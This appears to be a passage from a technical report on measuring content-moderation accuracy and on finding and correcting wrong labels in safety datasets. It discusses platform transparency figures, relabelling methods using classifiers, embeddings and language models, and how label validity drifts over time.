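The figures are not comparable across platforms, so they don't show that TikTok's systems find harm 600 times as reliably as YouTube's. YouTube might, for example, count everything its staff removed as a miss by its automated systems. TikTok's figures suggest a test set made up almost entirely of violating items, and YouTube's suggest one in which about 1% of items were violating. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of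 at least 0.89, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported. Snapchat may have used different samples or averaged results across countries.

Breakdowns by language are also patchy. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Even simple counts can conflict. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, while the Act's public database of moderation decisions contains about 170,000 such actions.

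Meta separately publishes "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. It reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and averages of around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. These figures are lower than the precision figures in the table, probably in part because they cover removals worldwide. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure has the same weakness as accuracy, because nearly all content is acceptable and stays up.

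### Appeals and reviewers' languages

Before the common template, Meta used a different indicator, the "automation overturn rate", which is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of that year. For users' posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Every language had a higher rate than the combined figure, so the two measures must cover different content.

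Meta warns that some reversals do not reflect errors and that some errors are never reversed. Because many users don't appeal, the possible error rates span a very wide range. For example, Facebook reduced the reach of 496,991 posts for nudity and sexual activity. Users complained about 86,405 of these decisions, and Facebook reversed 48,668, which is 56% of the complaints but only 10% of all the decisions. Assuming Facebook ruled correctly on every complaint, the overall error rate was 10% if all the unchallenged decisions were right, and 56% if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones.

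The same caution applies to the European Commission's statement that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. People presumably appeal most often when they think they have a good case. Appeals by people whose content was removed also provide no information about harmful posts that stayed up.

The Act's accuracy indicators cover automated systems, not human reviewers. Meta says that it regularly audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, but its report includes no accuracy rate for them. Platforms do disclose how many reviewers they have for each language. In the first half of 2025, Meta listed 635 for German, 3 for Estonian, 1 for Maltese and none for Irish. A year earlier, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024).

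Total staff numbers have since fallen. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts TikTok's staff at 3,738, down from 6,354 in its 2024 report, and reports a cut at Meta from about 7,700 to 5,900.

The number of moderators is a weak guide to the quality of their decisions. Trujillo and colleagues note that platforms may count a person once for every language they speak, and that X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. Some content, such as nudity, can be reviewed without language skills, and Meta had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for such material. Meta's figures also show no simple link between staffing and reversals. The overturn rate was 6.4% in Estonian, with three reviewers, and 23.1% in Italian, with 343. Estonian decisions may have been better, or Estonian users may have appealed less often.

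Very small review teams are harder to audit. Meta has only one Maltese reviewer, so it would have to bring in another Maltese speaker from outside the team to blindly relabel the work and find out how often that reviewer is wrong.

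## Finding and correcting wrong labels in existing datasets

An audit covers only a sample, so a dataset that fails one still contains many errors that nobody has located. Checking every label again is usually too expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimate that ten judgements per comment for Civil Comments, a public set of about two million online comments, cost roughly two million dollars. Teams therefore use software to pick out labels that look wrong, then relabel only those. (A label can also be out of date because a rule has changed, but these methods look for labels that were wrong from the start.)

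### Cross-scoring

A classifier may memorise the wrong labels in its training data, so it is much better at finding errors in messages it has not seen. In 2022, Markov and colleagues used this fact to search OpenAI's own training set, a procedure known as cross-scoring:

1. They split the training set into two halves.
2. They trained a separate model on each half.
3. Each model scored the half it had not been trained on.
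4. They flagged every message whose label conflicted with the model's prediction.
5. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged messages. If more than 30% had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged messages.

Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 messages have the wrong label, and the models predict the correct label for 92% of messages.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1,000 | 920 |
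| Correct label | 19,000 | 1,520 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,440 |

About 38% of the flagged labels are wrong, so annotators relabel all 2,440 flagged messages. These messages make up 12% of the dataset but contain 92% of its labelling errors.

Now suppose only 400 labels are wrong. The models flag 368 of them, along with 1,568 correct ones. Only 19% of the flagged labels are wrong, so the team does not relabel the whole group, and most of the 368 errors stay in the dataset. With these models, the team relabels the group once about 3.6% of all labels are wrong. With models that are right 96% of the time, it would do so at about 1.8%. Whether the 30% rule leads to relabelling therefore depends on the accuracy of the models as well as the share of labels that are wrong.

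Some threshold is sensible, because relabelling only helps if the new labels are wrong less often than the old ones, and flagged messages tend to be difficult to label. If annotators got 20% of the 2,440 wrong, 488 errors would remain instead of 920. If they got 40% wrong, there would be 976, slightly more than before.

The size of the audit also affects whether the team relabels the remaining messages. If auditors checked 50 flagged messages from the first example, there would be about a one in six chance that they would find 15 or fewer errors and the team would therefore not relabel the rest. If they checked 200, the chance of the team not relabelling the rest would be under 2%.

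Cross-scoring is good at finding stray mistakes but poor at finding consistent ones. If annotators always marked quoted slurs as hateful, both halves of the data would contain the mistake, both models would learn it, and their predictions would match the wrong labels. The Dawid–Skene model is also poor at detecting errors that annotators share. Markov and colleagues also looked for common phrases that misled the classifier by removing words from messages and checking how the score changed. This can expose some consistent errors, because a harmless phrase that always produces a high score may have been mislabelled throughout the data.

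### Comparing a text with its nearest neighbours

Zhu and colleagues look for wrong labels without training a new classifier. An existing language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The method assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, so if their recorded labels differ, at least one must be wrong. It can then treat the neighbours' labels as if several annotators had labelled the same text.

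The method first estimates how many labels are wrong. Let p be the true share of harmful texts, r the recall of the labels, and f their false-positive rate. Then:

share of texts labelled harmful = pr + (1 − p)f

share of neighbouring pairs with both labelled harmful = pr² + (1 − p)f²

share of neighbouring triples with all three labelled harmful = pr³ + (1 − p)f³

A computer can count the shares on the left, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. For example, if the shares are 22%, 16.4% and 14.59%, the solution is p = 0.2, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05. (Swapping the two classes gives a second solution, which the method can rule out by assuming that labels are right more often than wrong.)

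In a set of 10,000 texts, 2,200 would then be labelled "harmful", 400 of them wrongly, and 7,800 would be labelled "acceptable", 200 of them wrongly. The method ranks the texts within each label by how well their neighbours' labels match their own. It flags the 400 "harmful" and 200 "acceptable" texts with the poorest match and changes their labels.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to 11 datasets that developers can use to train harmless language models. Seven came from the categories of Civil Comments and four from collections of conversations with chatbots.

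| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments: obscene | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |
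| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% |

The average is 6.16%. These are the algorithm's estimates, and people did not verify every detection.

Much of what the method found in the two datasets with the highest figures probably resulted from how Zhu and colleagues converted the data, so those figures are weak evidence about the original annotators. In Anthropic's Harmless data, each label shows which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation harmless, even though both could be harmful. They also cut longer Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one resulting "harmful" example, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

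### What people found when they checked

Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators check 2,000 comments from the toxicity data, 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged. The annotators judged 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method detects 69% of errors (415 out of 604).

That figure would only apply to a dataset in which half the comments were flagged. In the real one, 4.82% were.

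| Per 100,000 comments | Number | Share with wrong labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,820 | 41.5% | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,180 | 18.9% | 17,989 |

If the in-house annotators were right, about 20% of all labels were wrong and the method found only a tenth of them. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. A comment counted as toxic if 30% of the original annotators had called it toxic, so an in-house annotator who sided with the other 70% would have recorded an error.

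The method was also much better at finding labels wrongly marked toxic than labels wrongly marked non-toxic. It changed 97 of the 1,000 flagged labels from toxic to non-toxic, and people agreed with 73 of those changes (75%). It changed the other 903 from non-toxic to toxic, and people agreed with only 342 (38%). A team that accepted every change would have corrected 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong.

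The method is therefore more useful for choosing which labels people should check. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it can save about 90% of the work of finding toxic comments mislabelled as non-toxic, but they assume that these make up only 3% of all comments. For errors of either kind, their check suggests a saving of about half, since 41.5% of flagged labels were wrong, compared with about 20% of all labels.

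Even so, classifiers trained on the changed labels did better. On the comments that the in-house annotators had checked, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for BERT and from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-2, another older language model. This is surprising because people had rejected most of the changes. One possible explanation is that most changes added toxic labels, which would make a classifier flag more comments as toxic. That could raise F1 on this test, because the method had flagged half of the test comments.

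### Nearly identical texts with opposite labels

Two texts can have similar embeddings but opposite safety labels, such as the threat "I'm torching that truck" and its denial, "I'm not torching that truck". Suppose nine of the denial's ten nearest neighbours are real threats, correctly labelled "harmful". Zhu and colleagues score a label from 0 to 1 by comparing it with its neighbours' labels. The denial's correct label, "acceptable", would score only 0.11, so their method would probably flag it and change it to "harmful". A real threat whose nearest neighbours are jokes could lose its correct label in the same way.

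Such texts also distort the estimate of how many labels are wrong. If every label is correct but a tenth of neighbouring texts belong to different classes, the method will count those differences as labelling errors and look for errors that do not exist.

Chatbot data contains many such pairs. Each item in SafeRLHF has one prompt and two separately labelled answers. A refusal and a set of instructions may follow the same long question, so most of the words are identical. The method can sometimes handle this. In one BeaverTails example, a user asks how to hack Amazon and the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally. The method correctly changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often it gets such cases wrong.

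Teams sometimes deliberately create near-identical texts with opposite labels, and a nearest-neighbour method might wrongly change those labels. For example, an early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently marked the phrase "black women." as hateful. To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

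Before using such a method, a team can test it on a few hundred similar pairs whose labels the team has already verified. If the method flags many of the correct labels, people should review its changes before they enter the dataset.

### Relabelling difficult prompts

Another option is to have people relabel the items that are hardest for a classifier. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) did this with WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained three models on a tenth of its English training prompts and used them to score the rest. For their new dataset, AIMS, they selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix, meaning written to get around a model's safeguards.

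Six university students relabelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted, then chose one of four levels from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". They could also mark a prompt for removal if it made no sense or was too ambiguous. When the four levels were combined into safe and harmful, 27.5% of the prompts had changed label, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

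Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the share of wrong labels in the rest of WildGuardMix is probably lower than 27.5%.

Even for these prompts, 27.5% is not a reliable error rate. Where several students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was only 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, only slightly less often than they disagreed with the original labels. Many of the changes may therefore be second opinions on unclear prompts rather than corrections of errors.

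The new labels seemed to help a little. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels, and its average F1 on held-out tests rose from 0.800 with the old labels to 0.811 with the new ones. Chance could explain much of this gain, since another classifier in the paper, with an F1 of 0.818, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.807 to 0.830. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised F1 to 0.822. It may therefore be worth collecting a written reason with each new label, which also gives reviewers something to check.

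### Errors and reasonable disagreement

When a new label differs from an old one, both may be defensible. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to change only labels that few people would defend. The method shows a language model several labelled examples, including the text in question with its existing label, and then asks the model to label that text. If the model gives a different label even though it could have copied the existing one, the method treats the existing label as unreasonable and replaces it.

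Most of the tests concerned emotions or moral judgements. One dataset covered slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed, where the correct harm label can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group. In the tests on emotions, the more capable models kept most of the real labels and rejected many random ones, while smaller models often copied whatever labels they were given. The method also rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels, which is another reason to keep the individual labels.

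This could suit descriptive annotation, where a cleaning method should not remove sincere minority views. But the model's training still determines which views it accepts. A team would need to check whether the method rejects some groups' labels more often than others'.

### A full human audit

A small dataset may not need a method of searching for wrong labels, because people can check every item. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checked all 1,000 items in a benchmark of agent trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI system takes while using tools to complete a task. Each trajectory is labelled safe or unsafe. Unsafe ones have three further labels, for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

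Two reviewers examined each trajectory and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. All five reviewers were authors of the paper. Later, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories from scratch.

| Label | Changed in the audit | Students' labels that differed from the final one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 5 (0.5%) | Not tested |
| Source of risk | 64 (13%) | 15% |
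| Way the agent failed | 67 (13%) | 33% |
| Resulting harm | 34 (7%) | 15% |

Five changes in 1,000 is a much lower rate than the 27.5% in AIMS, but the two projects worked differently. Li and colleagues generated their trajectories with software that set in advance whether each would be safe or unsafe, and they filtered out implausible results before the audit. They also checked everything, not just the hardest cases.

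The reviewers' instructions probably mattered as well. Reviewers changed a label only if the trajectory did not adequately support it, whereas the AIMS annotators started without a label. When two labels are defensible, a reviewer will tend to keep the existing one, while someone starting from scratch may choose the other.

Some of the 14 possible ways to fail are very similar, which may explain why the students still disagreed with a third of the labels for how the agent failed, even after the audit had made 165 changes to the detailed labels. Removing clear mistakes through a full audit does not make overlapping categories distinct.

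### Letting models relabel and people settle disputes

A full human audit of a large dataset would take too long, so many teams now have language models relabel everything and send only some items to people.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. The original datasets defined harm in different ways, so the team needed new labels under a single set of 15 categories. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separately labelled every conversation. The team accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on both whether the conversation was safe and which categories it violated. Trained annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

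Sending disputed items to people is a sensible use of their time, and the annotators had to pass an exam before starting. Mo and colleagues checked the annotators' work by reviewing a first batch of 200 conversations and then random samples every day. But they describe no such check of the labels on which the models agreed, which make up 62% of a benchmark they call human-annotated.

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes how FutureAGI, a company that sells safety classifiers, used one "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to review labels from public datasets and private company data. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a label for each item, and the authors checked samples of its proposed changes.

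| | Texts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Changes from acceptable to harmful | 341 | 1,353 |
| Changes from harmful to acceptable | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Share of labels the teacher disputed | 20.9% | 20.3% |

The authors explain that many original labels relied on keywords and ignored context, which would produce many false alarms. For images, they still kept every original "harmful" label and only allowed changes from not harmful to harmful. For texts, they allowed changes in both directions.

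The rule for texts is riskier. If the teacher were wrong about 5% of the 9,738 texts it cleared, 487 harmful texts would now be labelled "acceptable", more than the 341 harmful texts it newly found. The paper reports repeated checks but no error rate for the accepted changes, so it is hard to know whether this happened.

Any remaining mistakes also spread to other data, because the company turned its texts into synthetic speech and reused the text labels for the recordings. It also varied the speaker's emotion, which could make a reused label wrong, since a sentence that is harmless in a cheerful voice could be a threat in an angry one.

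The relabelled texts included the test set. A classifier trained on the teacher's labels was therefore tested on labels from the same teacher and could score well by repeating the teacher's mistakes.

### Errors on which every model agrees

GuardZoo's procedure sends a conversation to people only if the models disagree, so errors that all the models share escape review, as they do with human annotators. If all three models gave the same wrong label to 2% of conversations, for example because none of them recognised a new slang term for a drug, about 650 wrong labels would go unchecked. A higher confidence threshold would not help if the models were all very confident.

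Checking a random sample of the labels that the models agreed on can reveal the problem. If 650 of the 20,133 accepted labels were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 16 errors, from which the team could estimate that the whole group contained between about 370 and 1,030 errors. The people doing the check should not see the models' answers, and at least some of them need to know the slang. Zhu and colleagues found 189 apparent errors in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged comments, which they would have missed if they had checked only flagged comments.

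Rare categories need their own samples. Only 70 conversations in GuardZoo have child abuse as their only label, so a random sample of 500 from the whole benchmark would include about one of them. A team could also compare the models' answers with the labels from the original datasets and have people review any conversation where the two conflict. This would cost very little, though some conflicts would come from differences between the old and new definitions rather than from wrong labels.

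Shared errors can also make models look better than they are. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, the study that rejected nearly half of its crowdworkers' answers, used several language models to look for errors in four datasets about factual consistency. Depending on the dataset, the models disputed 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels. Experts reviewed the disputed items and found that 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels were wrong. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were errors.

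After the corrections, the models' measured performance rose by up to 15%. However, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* treated the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it. Suppose a model matches 850 of 1,000 labels, and experts judge the model correct on 60 of the other 150. Its accuracy appears to rise from 85% to 91%. But if 40 of the 850 matching labels are wrong, the model is wrong on those too, and its true accuracy is 87%. Reviewing a random sample of the matching labels would correct this bias.

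### Repeatable labels that change with the task

A team may run its labelling model twice, get almost the same labels, and conclude that they are reliable. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether such labels also survive small changes to the task. Seven language models labelled the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on screen layouts for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers varied three features of the task:

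- whether the model answered the two questions separately or together, and in which order;
- whether it received one tweet at a time or six;
- whether it also had to state its confidence.

This produced 12 versions of the task, and each model completed every version three times. The basic definitions and instructions stayed the same.

| Labels compared | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and version, repeated | 0.91 |
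| Same model, different version | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

Giving the models six tweets at a time lowered the share they marked as offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Depending on the model and version, the share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

No simple correction would remove these effects, because they varied from model to model. Sending six tweets at once raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. Human annotators are not a good guide either. Asking both questions together made people mark fewer tweets as offensive but made the models mark more. When the models did not have to state their confidence, their rates varied 1.4 times as much between versions as people's did for offensive language, and 1.9 times as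 much for hate speech. (The people and the models saw different sets of versions, so this comparison is approximate.)

The experiment did not test changes in wording, which could add more variation. If a team rewrites its definition of a threat between two rounds of relabelling, it should label the same sample with both prompts. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of the new prompt for corrected errors. The same applies if it starts sending messages in batches to save money.

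Reiter and colleagues also conclude that stated confidence cannot replace testing several versions, but their evidence is mixed. On average, the models' confidence was within 5 to 6 percentage points of how often their labels matched those from another version, which is fairly accurate. But it differed by 16 to 22 points from how often the labels matched an individual person's. Confidence also fell when the models received six tweets at once, so a fixed confidence threshold would send different items to people depending on the format.

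To find label errors, a team could run the model with two or three reasonable versions of the task prompt and have people review every item whose label changes. This would have caught some doubtful cases in a procedure like GuardZoo's, if the models agreed under one prompt but not another. People would still need to check a random sample of the items whose labels never change, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every version.

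## Keeping labels valid when content and rules change

A label that was correct when an annotator gave it can still cause a classifier to make errors a year later, because users invent slang, a product reaches new customers, or the company rewrites its rules. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives, and the right response depends on what has changed.

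### Four kinds of change

Suppose a team has labelled 100,000 messages, including "If he parks in my spot again I'm torching that truck." The team's rule counts a threat against property as violence if the act could injure someone.

| Change | Example | Are the old labels still right? | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of content | A games company adopts the chatbot, and players talk about burning trucks in the game | Yes, but few of them cover games | New samples from the game, with labels |
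| New frequency of harm | A parking dispute makes the news, and familiar kinds of threat become three times as common | Yes | A new threshold |
| New meaning or evasive wording | Users write "detailing" a truck when they mean burning it | Right for their time, but misleading for new messages | New samples and labels, and a check of old messages with the same words |
| New rule | The company decides that every threat to damage someone's property counts, except in games | Some are now wrong | New labels for the affected messages |

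A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability that content x deserves label y. A change in the mix of content affects p(x), and a change in how often each label occurs affects p(y). A new rule changes p(y | x). Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) call this "real" concept drift in *No Time Like the Present*. Their examples are new hate speech regulations and a manager's decision to restrict fewer comments. They call a change in the content alone "virtual" drift.

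New meanings don't fit neatly into either group. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. The same sentence can now need a different label, although nobody has changed the rule. Storing the date with each message partly solves this, because annotators can then judge an old message by what its words meant when the user wrote them.

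A new frequency of harm is the cheapest change to deal with. Suppose the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities at the old prevalence π, and harmful and acceptable messages each still look as they did before. The team can then convert the scores to the new prevalence π′:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If threats rise from 2% to 6% of messages, these odds grow by a factor of about 3.1. A message that scored 0.50 now has a 76% chance of being a threat. To keep acting on every message that is more likely than not to be harmful, the team should lower its threshold from 0.50 to 0.24. It needs a labelled sample of recent traffic to estimate the new prevalence, but it doesn't have to relabel the training set.

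Several changes often happen at once. The news story that makes threats more common may also introduce new names and slang, which would make the conversion above wrong.

### Relabelling a fixed set

A rise in "harmful" labels can also occur because annotators' standards have become stricter. To check for this, a team can have annotators relabel a fixed set of old messages from time to time.

| Messages | When labelled | Marked harmful |
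|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from January | January | 5.0% |
| The same 5,000 | June | 6.4% |
| 5,000 from June | June | 7.0% |

The first two rows contain the same messages, so the difference of 1.4 percentage points comes from the annotators. The last two rows both use the June standard, so the remaining 0.6 points come from the content. Without the middle row, the team would have attributed the whole increase to its users.

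Relabelling also measures the annotators' share more precisely than the content's share. Suppose that in June the annotators newly marked 100 of the January messages as harmful and cleared 30 others. The 95% confidence interval for their effect is about 1.0 to 1.8 points. The estimate for content is less precise because it compares two different sets of messages. Its interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6 points, so the content may not have changed.

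The team should mix the old messages into the ordinary queue, as with hidden gold items. People often contradict their own earlier labels, so the team should look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. If the changes in each direction cancel out, the annotators are inconsistent but their overall standard has stayed the same.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check how consistently its two annotators labelled. They labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, in random order and with 80 repeats each, and gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator marked 5.6% of the 2026 examples as "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. The repeats alone would not have established this change, because that annotator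 changed only two repeated labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily be chance. Eighty repeats are too few when the label of interest is rare, so a safety team would need to include many borderline and harmful messages in its fixed set.

Staff turnover can produce the same pattern as a change in standards. If half of the January annotators have left, the team should compare the remaining annotators' new labels with their own earlier ones, and test the newcomers separately.

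A change in the frequency of harm may itself shift people's standards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people sorted items into categories. When one category became rarer and people received no feedback on their answers, they counted more borderline items as belonging to it. When they received feedback, they became more cautious and missed more of the rare items. In visual search tasks, making targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Withholding feedback in those tasks mostly removed the extra caution without making people too lenient.

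If safety annotators behave similarly, those without feedback might call milder messages threats as real threats decline, so the measured threat rate would fall less than the true rate. Annotators who see their scores on gold items might instead miss more threats. A team could cause either effect by switching from actively selected messages, many of which are harmful, to random ones. However, this evidence comes mainly from visual tasks, and long records of individual safety annotators are scarce. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies hate speech labels from experts whose quality changes over time, but it simulates those changes.

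### Why public datasets fit production traffic poorly

Public datasets are an extreme case of a new mix of content, because none of the data came from the service. Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on them did badly on OpenAI's production traffic in 2022. The public examples were mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the messages users sent to OpenAI were usually much longer, and many contained worked examples that users wrote to show the model what they wanted.

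A classifier can learn accidental features of its training data. OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. It also tended to mark the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. The labels were correct, but the sample didn't represent how people use the words.

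Public data is also labelled under other people's rules. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI's classifier did better on test data labelled with OpenAI's own categories. On Jigsaw's comments, Perspective did better in four of the five categories, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of Jigsaw's training data. Some of OpenAI's categories matched Jigsaw's only roughly, so part of each gap comes from different definitions.

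### The domain-adversarial training objective

Production messages are plentiful, but labelling them is expensive. Markov and colleagues therefore tried to make better use of public labels with domain-adversarial training, which also uses unlabelled production messages. The method is meant to represent public and production text in the same way, so that what a classifier learns from one applies to the other.

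It first measures how different the two kinds of text look to the model:

L_d = | E_s[f_d(f_z(x))] − E_t[f_d(f_z(x))] |

The full objective combines this gap with the ordinary task of predicting labels:

min over θ_z, θ_c of { L_c + λ × (max over θ_d of L_d) }

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | A message |
| E_s, E_t | The average over the source data (labelled, mostly public) and over the target data (production messages, which need no labels) |
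| f_z | The feature extractor, which turns a message into an embedding |
| f_d | The domain critic, which turns an embedding into a single number |
| L_d | The gap between the critic's average output on the two sets |
| L_c | The classification loss, which is larger when the predicted categories are further from the labels |
| θ_z, θ_c, θ_d | The adjustable parameters of the feature extractor, the classifier's final layers and the critic |
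| λ | The weight on the gap, which Markov and colleagues set to 0.01 |

The objective trains the critic to make the gap as large as possible, so the critic uses any difference between public text and production text, such as length or hashtags. It also trains the feature extractor to shrink that gap while still predicting the labels well. If this training succeeds, the embeddings no longer carry much information about where a message came from.

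The critic could inflate the gap by multiplying its output by a large number. To prevent this, Markov and colleagues kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. With this limit, the largest gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of embeddings would have to move to match the other. They found training more stable with this critic than with an older version that classifies each message as source or target.

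The method can't fix labels that follow a different rule, because the critic never receives production labels. If harm is much more common in the public data than in production, making the two sets match overall could also wrongly push some harmful public examples towards harmless production messages.

### Public, synthetic and production data compared

Markov and colleagues tested the method with three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public examples. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production messages. The adapted models used another 100,000 unlabelled production messages. The table gives AUPRC on production messages, averaged over three training runs.

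| Category | Public | Public, adapted | + Synthetic | + Synthetic, adapted | + Production | + Production, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
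| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |

With public data alone, adaptation helped in every category and raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Labelled production messages raised it much further, to 0.621, without any adaptation. Size does not explain this result, even though the third set was the largest, because the 69,000 synthetic examples had raised the self-harm score by only 0.023.

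Extremely graphic violence is the one exception. There, adaptation on public and synthetic data (0.507) beat production labels without adaptation (0.443).

However, adaptation lowered the score for hate from 0.551 to 0.476 when the training set included synthetic examples, and from 0.843 to 0.818 when it included production labels too. With production labels, the scores for violence and sexual content also fell slightly, though these small drops could be chance. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model failed to find one representation that suited both kinds of text. A team could therefore gain a lot from adaptation when it starts with no production labels for a category, but has little reason to use it once it has plenty.

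Synthetic data helped Markov and colleagues only when they controlled its quality. They had GPT-3 generate twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained. They labelled these automatically, counting a text as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text or had contained only harmful examples. Adding this data made the classifier worse. They suspect that the noisy labels confused a model that already had many good ones. Performance improved noticeably when they instead sent generated texts for rare categories to be labelled.

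### Training on earlier content and testing on later content

Developers usually split a dataset into training and test examples at random, so both come from the same period. A deployed classifier, however, always judges content newer than its training data. Researchers can imitate deployment by training on earlier content and testing on later content.

Several studies have done so. Justen and colleagues used comments from a large German newspaper and also describe an Italian study by Florio and colleagues. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested ten language models on hate speech in tweets. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

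| Study | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florio and colleagues | Italian tweets, 2015–2017 | September 2018 to February 2019 | F1 fell by 0.23 and 0.28 for two classifiers within six months |
| Justen and colleagues | November 2018 to November 2019 | November 2019 to June 2020 | F1 fell from 0.655 in the first month to 0.473 in the last |
| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | September 2013 to early March 2015 | The next ten days or so | Accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with some training data from the test period |
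| Piet and colleagues | The first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023 | The following nine months | The share of missed jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% |

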